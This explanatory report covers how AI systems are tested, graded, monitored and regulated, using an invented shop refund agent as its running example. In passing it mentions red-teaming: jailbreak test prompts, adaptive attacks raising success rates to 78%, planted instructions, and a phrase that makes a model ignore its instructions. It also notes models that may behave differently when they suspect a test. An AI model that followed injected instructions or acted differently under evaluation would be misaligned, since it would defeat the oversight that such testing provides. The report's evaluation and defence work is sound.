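The review also causes delays. Private laboratories can hire more testers when demand rises, but the same government staff review all their reports. Vendors have often waited more than a year after their laboratory finished testing. The programme responded by issuing interim certificates, which follow a lighter review and last two years instead of the usual five.

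If a hypothetical AI validation office received 50 reports a month and could review 40, it would have a queue of 120 after a year, and a new report would wait three months. After two years, the wait would be six months. A shop that changes its AI agent every two months would receive a certificate for a version it no longer uses.

Cryptographic vendors have a milder form of this problem. Each certificate applies to one version, so when a vendor fixes a security flaw, its customers may have to choose for a time between the validated version and the safer one. The problem would be worse for refund agents because they change more often than encryption software.

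The programme found that it could speed up part of the work by testing encryption algorithms automatically, because an algorithm has one correct output for a given input and key. People still have to judge the design of the module around the algorithm. A programme for testing AI could divide its work in the same way, checking refunds against the database automatically and leaving the rest to human reviewers. It could also let accredited laboratories approve small changes themselves, while the government inspects a sample of their decisions.

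### Lessons from eight other fields

Microsoft asked outside experts for case studies of testing in eight fields, from civil aviation to genome editing. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports their common finding that every testing system trades some aims, such as safety, against others, such as speed and innovation.

In aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals, products undergo strict tests before they enter use. These tests give strong assurance but are expensive and slow to adapt. They often grew out of well-documented failures and draw on decades of detailed standards, which AI lacks. In pharmaceuticals, the experts saw a possible trade-off between emphasising tests before approval and monitoring medicines afterwards.

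Cybersecurity, by contrast, often uses tests to find risks rather than mainly to trigger enforcement, because networks and attackers change constantly. The cryptographic programme is an exception, since it gives products a pass or fail before purchase. That approach suits a small module with a precise specification better than it would suit a company's whole network. The refund agent seems more like the network, since it reads strangers' messages and depends on a database and a model that can both change.

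The experts also agreed that early design choices matter because they are hard to undo. Stewart Baker, who wrote the cybersecurity study, said that such choices often reflect the "DNA" of the historical moment in which people make them. The studies of genome editing and nanoscience add that it is hard to set limits on risk before anyone knows how a general-purpose technology will be used. For example, an error rate of 2% may be acceptable for £40 refunds but not for insulin doses.

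Microsoft recommends that testers define exactly what they measure, follow standard methods and report results in a form that helps people make decisions. These three recommendations are hard to object to. It also wants reliable tests of whole systems as well as models. Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in flexible rules, which is worth bearing in mind when it praises adaptability.

### Three joint tests by government institutes

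If several laboratories test the same model, a buyer can compare their results to judge how far to trust any one laboratory. The network of government institutes now called NAAIMES has published three joint exercises, and the first comes closest to such a comparison.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the network's report under its old name, gives these scores:

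| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Instructions for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic, with no examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

(An F1 score combines how much of the right answer the model gave with how much of what it gave was right.)

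On the mathematics problems, the Singapore and United States scores were 6.5 points apart, although both teams had used the same worked examples in their prompts. The three teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write. After the corrections, the Singapore and United States scores were 0.2 points apart. The British score remained a little lower, by more than the reported margins of error.

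The gap of 9.4 points on the reading test arose because the Americans spent more time on their prompt and told the model to reason before answering, while the British gave it basic instructions. Both scores can be correct, because they measure what the model does with different amounts of help. A standard that specified only the model and the questions would not remove this gap.

The second exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested the safeguards of two open models in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Australia and Japan each repeated one of them on a slightly different computing set-up. People and an AI grader then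 marked the answers.

Much of the difficulty came from marking the answers. One prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test whether a model would help to infringe copyright. The Canadian team, which was marking the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada, so the model had no reason to refuse. French and English markers also disagreed about whether two similar answers gave enough detail to be harmful.

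The AI grader was too lenient to use alone. People judged 81 of one model's 400 Japanese answers unacceptable, and the grader caught only 41 of those. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. It never rejected an answer that people accepted, so a tester could trust only its rejections. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the human markers could see its ratings before giving their own.

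The third exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), fixed that by keeping the AI verdicts off the main marking sheet. It tested agents instead of chatbots. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Agents were harder to mark because they might start a harmful task and then stop to ask a question. People counted that as a failure, but the AI graders sometimes didn't.

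The other half, led by the British, used hacking exercises. The British, Australian and EU teams ran two open models and changed one setting at a time to see which mattered. Most settings made little difference. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, clearly worsened one model's performance but not the other's, probably because the second model had further settings that limited its randomness. A laboratory that reports only the temperature therefore doesn't give others enough information to repeat its test.

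Some failures were the testers' fault. One task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused four failures in ten attempts. In another, the agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser, and both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. Seah and colleagues note that a more capable model could probably have worked around many of these faults. Even so, a laboratory that doesn't read its transcripts may report faults in its own test environment as weaknesses in the model.

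The institutes learned a lot about methods from these exercises, but the second and third were not designed to compare laboratories. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that in all three, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the analysis tools. There is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of them, though Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise. The records may be incomplete, and either country may have preferred its role.

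Adan and colleagues want every participant to get direct access to the models and lead part of the work. One reason is fairness, and another is technical. The AI graders in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the institutes with speakers of those languages had little control over the graders. Comparing laboratories also requires each one to run the test itself, because if Singapore runs everything and makes a mistake in its code, everyone else will analyse the same wrong answers.

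### A proficiency test with five laboratories

A proficiency test is a routine way to compare laboratories. An organiser gives several laboratories the same item to measure without telling them the expected result. For example, five laboratories might each run 200 conversations with the same refund agent.

The organiser needs an assigned value, which is its best estimate of the right answer, and a standard deviation that sets the acceptable variation between competent laboratories. Here the assigned value is 82 and the standard deviation is 3. Each laboratory's z-score is its result minus the assigned value, divided by the standard deviation.

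| Laboratory | Score | Calculation | z-score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | (81 − 82) ÷ 3 | −0.3 | Satisfactory |
| B | 83 | (83 − 82) ÷ 3 | 0.3 | Satisfactory |
| C | 82 | (82 − 82) ÷ 3 | 0.0 | Satisfactory |
| D | 84 | (84 − 82) ÷ 3 | 0.7 | Satisfactory |
| E | 71 | (71 − 82) ÷ 3 | −3.7 | Must explain itself |

By the usual convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 in either direction requires action. Even if all five laboratories are competent and their results follow a normal distribution, at least one will get a z-score beyond 2 in either direction in about one round in five. A result as far out as Laboratory E's is very unlikely to be due to chance.

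Laboratory E reads its transcripts and finds that it had set a short limit on the agent's replies. The limit cut the agent off in 22 conversations before it could issue a correct refund, and the grader marked these as failures. Those failures explain the whole gap, since 22 of 200 is 11 percentage points. The laboratory raises the limit and tests again with fresh cases, because it now knows what score to expect on the old ones. Until then, its accreditor might suspend its accreditation for this kind of test, and the laboratory should tell its recent clients about the fault.

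The organiser has to choose both numbers carefully. If it had used the average of the five results, 80.2, and their standard deviation, about 5.3, Laboratory E's z-score would have been only −1.7, which is satisfactory. The laboratory's mistake would have gone undetected because it lowered the average and widened the spread.

The standard deviation also has to allow for chance. With 200 randomly chosen conversations and a true score of 82%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so a limit of 3 points leaves little room for other sources of variation. If each laboratory ran only 50 conversations, the standard deviation from chance would be about 5.4 points, and competent laboratories would often fail. The organiser could ask for more conversations or give every laboratory the same cases.

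Finding the right answer is harder for AI than for most products. The organiser could take the median of the laboratories' results, which is also 82 here, but four laboratories that rent the same faulty AI grader might agree on the wrong number. A safer method is to build a test item with a known fault, such as an ordinary program that imitates a refund agent and is written to get 18% of a fixed set of cases wrong, so that its true score is 82%. This would check whether laboratories can run and mark a test correctly, but not whether they can write good cases or get the best performance from a real model.

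The item must also stay the same throughout the round. A hosted model can change between one laboratory's test and the next, so the organiser should send out a fixed copy that each laboratory runs itself. The organiser should also keep individual results confidential at first, so that laboratories have less reason to compare results before submitting them.

### Is it too early for standards?

The strongest reason to wait is that AI testing is young and a bad method could last for decades. FIPS 140-2, the previous standard for cryptographic modules, dates from 2001, and its certificates remained active until 21 September 2026. AI testing methods have changed much faster. A standard written in 2022 would have been little help in testing agents that use tools, and one written today might tie laboratories to a benchmark that every model will soon pass.

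NIST's planned standard on testing would set out terms, aims and a way to choose methods, and leave the methods themselves mostly to an appendix, so it would be slow to go out of date. But it may be too general to make two laboratories agree. It would not have prevented the disagreement over GSM8K, which came from details such as the limit on the length of a reply.

It seems better to standardise different things at different speeds. Definitions, record-keeping and the rules for a proficiency test will probably still make sense in ten years. ISO/IEC 17025 already lets a laboratory develop new methods if it shows that they are fit for purpose. Test cases and lists of attacks need replacing much more often, and belong in guidance that a small group can revise quickly, such as the network's guide of July 2026. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's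 Department of Industry, describes the guide as help for third-party evaluators and for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

Waiting also has a drawback, because without an agreed method each seller can choose the test that makes its agent look best. Who writes the first version also matters. Adan and colleagues warn that organisations with plenty of computing power have drafted most of the minimum standards for independent evaluation so far, and may have assumed resources that others lack. A standard that only five rich laboratories can meet would lengthen the queue and leave some languages without a competent tester.

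Proficiency tests can help a certifier decide when a method is ready to use. Suppose the certifier wants to require a score of at least 80. In the first round above, four laboratories would pass the agent and one would fail it, so certification would depend on which laboratory the seller chose. The certifier should wait until competent laboratories have agreed to within a few points over several rounds, and should set an expiry date for the method when adopting it.

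## Turning results into decisions and keeping them current

Even if five laboratories agree that a refund agent makes the right decision in 82% of cases, the shop can't tell from that number alone whether to launch it. The shop needs a rule, chosen in advance, for which results are good enough. It also needs a way to notice when a good result has gone out of date. (All figures for the shop are still invented.)

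### Three kinds of pass mark

The shop can rule out some failures completely, compare the agent with something else, or set a fixed threshold.

| Pass mark | Rule for the refund agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Failure never tolerated | Any leak of another customer's data is a fail | A test without leaks doesn't prove that none will happen |
| Comparison | At least as accurate as the previous version, or as staff | The previous version or the staff may not be good enough |
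| Fixed threshold | Wrongly grants no more than 2 of 100 late requests | The number may be arbitrary |

These rules can conflict. Suppose a new version of the agent wrongly grants 3% of late requests, while the old version granted 6% and staff grant 5%. The new version also gives out a stranger's address once in 1,000 privacy trials. It makes fewer errors on late requests than the old version or the staff, but it misses the threshold and has leaked data. The shop has to fix the leak and retest, as Singapore AISI advises.

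It is harder to decide what to do about the 3%. If the shop rejects the agent for missing the threshold, staff will keep making more mistakes than the agent would. But customers can try an agent repeatedly and share any wording that works, so its error rate could rise after launch. The comparison is also fair only if staff and the agent decide the same cases with the same information.

No single pass mark suits every AI system, because they do such different jobs. MLCommons asks, for example, whether 80% reliability would be enough when lives depend on a system. But a shop can work out a threshold from its own costs. If the agent saves £1.20 of staff time on each late request and a wrong refund costs £40, the saving disappears at an error rate of 3% (1.20 ÷ 40). A limit of 2% leaves some margin. The cost of a leaked address is much harder to estimate, which is one reason to rule out leaks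 completely.

### How AILuminate turns results into grades

Many buyers can't run tests or calculate thresholds, and would like a simple grade from someone else. MLCommons provides one through AILuminate, its safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced it, explains that the overall grade should help nontechnical people with questions such as "Should I buy this system?"

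MLCommons says the official test has 12,000 unpublished prompts per language, covering 12 kinds of hazard. A group of AI graders marks each reply as acceptable or as a violation of MLCommons' standard, and the system's score is its percentage of violations. For every grade except the highest, MLCommons compares this score with a reference, which is the worse score of the two best performers among small, openly available models.

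The last column of the table assumes an invented reference score of 2%.

| Grade | Rule | Violations, if the reference score is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% violations | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference score | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference score | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | At least 1.5 times the reference score | 3% to 6% |
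| Poor | At least three times the reference score | 6% or more |

A "Good" system could therefore give about 120 to 360 unacceptable replies to the 12,000 prompts. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines "Good" as a level of safety that is competitive at the current state of the art, so a system with that grade may still not be safe enough for a particular job.

A system's grade can also change even if the system stays the same. A system with 1.2% violations is "Good" against a reference of 2%. If small open models improve and the reference falls to 0.7%, the same system becomes "Fair".

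An overall grade can hide one very bad category. Suppose a system has 0.5% violations in 11 categories and 12% in the twelfth. Its overall score is about 1.5%, which is still graded "Good". MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, so a careful buyer could find the problem.

MLCommons designed the graders to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly reject many acceptable replies. The reference system is subject to the same bias, which reduces the effect on grades, but a system's margin of error can still span several grades.

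The benchmark covers only single messages and replies, and it leaves out bias, inaccurate medical advice and expert attackers. In a related study, the firm PRISM Eval adapted its attacks to the model it was testing and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. A good grade on a fixed list of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a persistent attacker.

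The shop could sensibly use AILuminate to exclude poor models before it builds anything. It would then have to test its own agent, because none of AILuminate's 12 hazards is about refunds.

### What a report should contain

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes detailed rules for reports. These organisations are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems, but any tester could use most of the advice. Under these rules, a report on the refund agent might include the following.

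| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Version 3.2 of the agent, with its model, instructions, returns policy and tools as of 9 November 2026 |
| Intended use | Refunds of up to £150 for signed-in customers who write in English |
| Conditions | A copy of the shop's systems, with the fraud filter on and up to 600 customers at once |
| Human control | Staff decide larger refunds and can reverse any decision |
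| Exclusions | Telephone calls and gift cards |
| Result and uncertainty | 4 wrong refunds in 250 late requests, or 1.6%; the true rate could plausibly be 0.4% to 4% |
| What the tester couldn't test | Whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, because the developer gave no access to its internals |

Kalkar and colleagues recommend that testers write a plan before testing, record any later changes to it, and report planned tests separately from those added along the way. Results from the unplanned tests are more likely to be due to chance.

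For each serious problem, the report should describe what evidence would show the company has fixed it. The company can then fix the problem or dispute the finding. After a fix, the tester checks that it works and hasn't broken anything related. Any dispute the two sides can't settle stays on the record.

### Why "insufficient evidence" must be a permitted result

The 1.6% rate of wrong refunds in the table is below the shop's limit of 2%, but the true rate could be twice the limit. A tester who has to choose between "pass" and "fail" can only guess. If "insufficient evidence" is also allowed, the shop can pay for more test cases. For example, 20 wrong refunds in 2,000 late requests would put the plausible range at about 0.6% to 1.5%, entirely below the limit, and the system would pass.

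Evidence may also be missing because someone withholds it. If testers treated missing records as a sign that nothing was wrong, a company with embarrassing records would benefit from hiding them. For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid outcome. They describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data from its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency couldn't provide it completely or on time, which delayed the audits.

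Timid testers may use the phrase to avoid giving bad news, so they should have to name the missing evidence, describe how they tried to get it, and explain what would settle the question. The shop also has to decide what to do while it collects more data. It might let the agent handle refunds of up to £20.

### Who should see the results

A full report may contain trade secrets, customer data and attacks that still work. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving different readers different amounts of it.

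| Reader | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| The company under assessment, and the body that oversees the testers | The full report and records |
| A regulator or court | The full report and records, when the company has to correct something |
| People settling a dispute | The parts relevant to the dispute |
| The developer and the deployer | Findings about their own system and responsibilities, without the other's secrets |
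| Standards bodies, certifiers and policymakers | Anonymous results combined from many evaluations |
| The public | A standard statement of what the test covered, the overall result and its limits |

For example, the shop would learn how the rented model handles refunds but not how the developer trained it. Kalkar and colleagues would apply the same rule to tests commissioned for a purchase or an insurance policy.

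This would give the public more than it gets from the American centre's confidential tests of developers' models. But regulators would see the full report mainly when the tester had found a problem, so they would depend on the oversight body to notice a tester who was too lenient. Someone would also have to decide which findings the shop needs and which are the developer's secrets. If a phrase makes the model ignore its instructions, the shop needs to know the phrase to block it, but the developer may want as few people as possible to know it.

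### How an unchanged score can conceal a change

Suppose the shop updates its agent and runs the same 500 test cases on the old and new versions. Each version fails 20 cases, so both score 96%.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 465 | 15 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 5 |

The update has fixed 15 failures and introduced 15 new ones, so anyone who saw only the two scores would think nothing had changed. Perhaps the old version wrongly refused 15 refunds for gifts, while the new one handles gifts well but pays 15 refunds to people who quote a stranger's order number. Staff would still be double-checking gift refunds and not checking for the fraud.

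The tester should therefore compare versions case by case, but also allow for chance. If an agent had a 4% chance of failing on every case, and the tester ran the same version twice, on average about 19 cases would fail only in the first run and about 19 only in the second. To find the real changes, the tester can run each of the 30 cases whose results changed ten more times on each version. At 24p a conversation, this costs £144. If the new version fails a case nine times in ten and the old version never does, the update almost certainly caused the failure.

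### When to retest

MLCommons requires companies that advertise their AILuminate results to present a system as untested if they change its standing instructions. They must also label results from retired versions of the benchmark as obsolete. Kalkar and colleagues similarly want testers to reassess a system when its model changes and not to assume that a result holds for different customers, countries or ways of working.

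A shop that edits its agent's instructions every week can't afford a full test each time. However, running its 500 saved cases costs only £120, so it can do that after every change and keep the full test for larger ones. Its rules might look like this:

| Trigger | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Someone corrects spelling in the instructions | The 500 saved cases |
| The returns policy gains a new exception | The saved cases, new cases about the exception, and attacks that exploit it |
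| The shop adjusts the fraud filter | Fraud attacks, ordinary refunds and speed |
| Mistakes with real customers rise above an agreed level | The saved cases and new ones like the mistakes; everything if the cause is unclear |
| The agent gets a new model or a powerful new tool | Everything |
| The shop enters a new country or adds a language | Everything, with new cases |
| Six months pass without a full test | Everything, with some new cases |

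The shop can follow these rules only if it knows that something has changed, which is hard to detect with a rented model. A new contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal buying agency, requires suppliers to report within seven calendar days any material change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards, makes its output more biased, or degrades its performance or truthfulness (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may also run its own automated assessments and suspend use of the model at any time.

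The shop could ask for a similar clause, though a small customer might not get it. Even if it did, the agent could have about 9,300 conversations in the seven days before the warning arrived, and the supplier would usually be the first to judge whether a change was material. The shop could also run the 50 fixed conversations from its load tests every day, for £12.

### Monitoring after release

Testers can't anticipate everything that real customers will do, so someone also has to watch the system in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the American centre in 2025. Their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, 2026), divides monitoring into six categories.

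| Category | Question | What the shop might watch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Wrong refunds and wrong refusals |
| Operations | Is the service steady? | Reply times, failed lookups and cost |
| Human factors | Do people understand it and get good answers? | Customers who ask for a person or misunderstand a decision |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Fraud attempts and planted instructions |
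| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether it tells customers that they are talking to a machine |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Whether some groups lose valid refunds more often |

The academic papers focused relatively more on security, while the practitioners at the workshops focused relatively more on human factors. Public testing has a similar imbalance.

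Most of the methods have a known weakness. Programs can check every log entry, but the logs may be scattered among the shop, the model's provider and the payment company. People can't review conversations fast enough to keep up with a busy system. Workshop participants expected customers to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Field studies show how people really use a product, but one participant complained that approval can take months. Incident reports depend heavily on what reaches the news, and the public databases that collect them each use their own criteria.

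Participants also lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and often didn't know what to measure or what to do when they found something odd. They had not agreed on who should monitor a system or how often to retest it. Suppliers have little incentive to report incidents. Some of these problems are organisational, so better software wouldn't solve them.

The shop's hardest problem is probably the lack of correct answers to check the agent against. In a test, the shop knows who is owed a refund, but with real customers someone has to work it out. Staff could check a random 200 of the agent's refund decisions each month. If the agent normally gets 4% wrong, they should find about eight mistakes. The shop might investigate whenever they find 14 or more. With the error rate still at 4%, chance would lead to an investigation about once in 32 months, while a doubled error rate would lead to one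 in about three months out of four.

### Turning incidents into test cases

Rao and colleagues recommend using what people learn from monitoring to improve tests before release. Suppose a customer writes from a shared family account and the agent refunds the wrong person's order. The shop could turn this into a test as follows:

1. Save the logs and find the cause.
2. Recreate the conversation with invented names and orders.
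3. Run it several times on the faulty version. If that version never fails, the test hasn't captured the problem.
4. Write variations, such as a couple or two flatmates, so that engineers can't pass by fixing only the original conversation.
5. Fix the agent, run the new cases and the 500 old ones, and keep them all for later versions.

The shop should report the score on these cases separately, because it chose them for being difficult. Suppose it adds 50 incident cases to the 500, and the agent fails ten of the 50 as well as its usual 20. Its score would fall from 96% to 94.5%, even though the agent is no worse.

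Reviewing incidents also can't replace the monthly random sample, because a customer may complain if the agent refuses a valid refund but probably won't if it pays them £40 by mistake.

### How buyers use the results

The American government both tests AI and buys a lot of it. In March 2026, its testing centre signed an agreement with GSA covering USAi, a shared platform where federal agencies try out and use AI tools. The centre will choose and interpret benchmarks and do some hands-on testing, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) also describes plans for guidelines for assessments before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. By June, more than 25 agencies were using the platform and GSA planned to add another 16 by the end of 2026, according to Bordoloi's *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More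 Federal Agencies* (2026).

GSA began charging for USAi in September and now presents shared testing as one of the benefits. Ryan Palmer, who leads its AI architecture, said GSA handles buying and testing so that agencies "can just rapidly turn the key", according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). This should prevent a lot of duplicated work. But a tool that summarises press releases well may do badly on medical claims, so each agency will still need to test tools for its own use.

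Banks also want help judging suppliers. They could use NIST's draft standard on documentation to decide what evidence to ask an AI supplier for, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Push Could Give Banks a Common Test for AI Vendors* (2026). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, is in early talks about an organisation that would certify technology suppliers after voluntary checks, as American Banker's *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* (2026) reported in August.

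There is less evidence about how insurers use test results. To price a policy for the refund agent, an insurer would need to know how often the agent makes each kind of mistake and how much each one costs. An overall safety grade gives neither figure. The insurer might also require retesting after a change of model as a condition of cover, since it would otherwise be insuring an untested system.

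### Will people read a pass as a general seal of safety?

PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) predicts that banks and other regulated companies may treat the government's voluntary tests of AI models as something close to "a seal of inspection". That would be a serious mistake, because tests of a model's hacking abilities don't show how well a bank's own system resists hackers, or whether a loan assistant gives customers correct answers. The process also isn't a condition for releasing a model, so a model that went through it may not have passed anything.

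So far, this is only a prediction about banks. GSA's contract clause is more careful, because it lets the government retest a model after buying it. But relying on a pass is still tempting, especially for buyers with no testers of their own. A pass may also gain legal value. Under a pilot that Connecticut approved in May 2026, companies can use verification as supporting evidence in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

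Few people read long lists of limitations at the back of a report, so it seems better to put the main limitations next to the result, where people are more likely to quote them together. For example, a report might say, "In November 2026, version 3.2 met the shop's limits for refunds of up to £150 in English. This result does not cover other uses, and expires when the model changes."

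## Dividing the work among governments, standards bodies and private evaluators

The shop can set its own limits, hire a tester and act on the report. Pupils who use an AI tutor at school can't inspect it and had no say in choosing it, so someone else has to decide whether it needs an independent test, what the tester should measure and what happens if the results are bad. Kalkar and colleagues, who drew up the rules for reports, would give these jobs to separate bodies.

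### The jobs, and who would do them

Their example is a tutor that an education company builds on a model from a frontier developer (one of the companies with the most advanced models). The details of the case below are invented.

| Job | Body that would do it | For the tutor | Does the body exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Legislature | Decides that AI tutors for children need an independent test | Yes |
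| Writing standards | Standards body, such as ISO | Defines what the test and the report must cover | Yes |
| Validating methods | Research laboratory or measurement institute | Checks whether an AI grader marks the tutor's explanations as teachers would | Candidates such as NIST do, but without this mandate |
| Certifying people | Accredited certification body | Examines the individual evaluators | No |
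| Designating testers | Designation and oversight body | Approves an organisation to test education products and reviews its work | Only beginnings, in a few American states |
| Testing | Independent verification organisation (IVO) | Tests the version that pupils will use | Testing firms do, but without this status |
| Settling disputes | Arbitration authority for access; panel of other testers for findings | Decides whether the company must hand over pupils' conversations | No |
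| Enforcing | Regulator or court | Orders the company to fix or withdraw the tutor | Yes, where a law gives it the power |

Suppose the law requires a test before schools can use the tutor. A committee picks a tester whose designation covers both AI and education. The tester asks the developer how it trained and tested the model, and asks the education company for conversations from a trial in schools. The company objects that these contain children's names and offers copies with the names removed. The arbitration authority decides whether the copies are enough.

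The tester finds that the tutor explains 9% of fractions problems wrongly, and the company disputes the marking. A panel of testers who took no part in the first test reviews the disputed answers and upholds the finding. The company and the oversight body get the full report, while parents get a short public statement. The regulator then decides whether the company has to fix the tutor before term starts.

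### Why some jobs need separate bodies

Kalkar and colleagues base this division on four principles. One is that testers provide evidence and somebody else decides what to do about it. An error rate of 9% may be acceptable for optional practice at home but not for marking exams, and a testing firm has no special right to make that choice for parents. Almost none of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues reviewed can act on their own findings. By this principle, that is a problem only where no regulator can act on them either.

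Another principle is that those who set the rules should not apply them. A tester that could also define a "wrong explanation" might choose a definition that makes answers quick to mark or makes its next client likely to pass.

A separate oversight body would also check the work of the testers who apply the rules. It would review a random selection of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that attract credible complaints. If it found an unsupported conclusion, the tester would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. The oversight body wouldn't test products itself, because it would then be reviewing its own work.

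Finally, those who pay for a test don't control it, which is why a committee rather than the education company picks the tester.

This arrangement involves many organisations in testing one tutor. The American programme for cryptographic modules needs fewer, because NIST both writes the standard and helps review the laboratories' reports. A small country could probably merge some of the jobs, for example by letting one agency write the standards and designate the testers. It seems more important to keep the tester separate from the company, and the tester's reviewer separate from both, because otherwise someone would have a direct reason to overlook mistakes.

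Kalkar and colleagues don't want an IVO for every product either. The same model might screen job applicants at one company and draft emails at another, and perhaps only the first use needs an outside test. They suggest lawmakers consider how severe and reversible the harm could be, how sensitive the data is, how independently the system acts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, and whether those people can challenge its decisions. Existing oversight may also be good enough.

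By these criteria, the refund agent probably doesn't need an IVO. Staff can easily reverse a wrong refusal, and customers can complain. The strongest argument for an outside test is that the agent handles addresses and orders.

### What American laws require

California, Connecticut and Illinois passed laws on AI evaluators in 2026, and two federal proposals appeared that year. The table's entries for Illinois and the federal proposals are based on a summary by Kalkar and colleagues that was current in October.

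| Text | Who or what is assessed | By whom | For what | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | AI models and systems whose owners choose an assessment | IVOs designated by a state agency | Risks posed by the model or system | No |
| California AB 1405 | Organisations that have a "covered AI audit" | Registered auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law | Only the auditor's registration, from 2029 |
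| Connecticut pilot | AI models whose owners volunteer | Up to five approved IVOs | Injury, property damage, privacy harms and other harms | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Competent, financially independent auditors | Catastrophic risks | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Very large frontier developers | IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce | Catastrophic risks | It would be, every six months |
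| Great American AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | IVOs licensed mainly by the American testing centre | Catastrophic risks | The draft outlines two audits a year |

Under the final text of California's SB 813, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), companies that develop, deploy or operate AI do not have to hire an IVO. Kalkar and colleagues write that would-be IVOs must obtain their designation by 2028, but the text instead requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. The first designations may therefore come later.

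Earlier versions of the bill gave companies more reason to volunteer. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one version would have let private bodies certify models. If a certified model harmed someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it. Lawmakers also dropped a proposed commission that, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, would have written minimum standards and more demanding "advanced safety standards".

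From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit to register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state agency can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the Attorney General. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within a year of auditing it, but the final version bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

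SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a firm that only measures how often an agent issues wrong refunds probably won't have to register.

The Connecticut pilot runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) gives it a broad list of harms but refers throughout to AI models. Kalkar and colleagues class the pilot as covering systems, but if officials read "models" narrowly, the IVOs might never examine the instructions and tools that a shop adds to a model.

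In a press release from Fathom, an organisation that supports IVOs, Johns Hopkins University professor Gillian Hadfield said that the government sets the safety outcomes and licensed experts verify that companies meet them. The application rules give the experts a larger role, because each applicant proposes its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, with its own measures and targets, as an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) confirms. The state still chooses which applicants to approve, but a tester that proposes the standard it will test against comes close to both setting the rules and applying them.

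The federal draft has a similar problem, because it would have the American testing centre license IVOs although the centre already tests models and writes testing guidelines. The centre's small budget would also leave little money for supervising others. The draft would override some state laws on AI and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. The separate FRONTIER AI Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both houses pass it first.

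Every audit in the table that is or would be compulsory concerns catastrophic risk, while audits under the laws with a wider scope are voluntary. None of the six texts requires anyone to check that a product works reliably. Two other states have done less so far. Virginia has commissioned a study of IVOs, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

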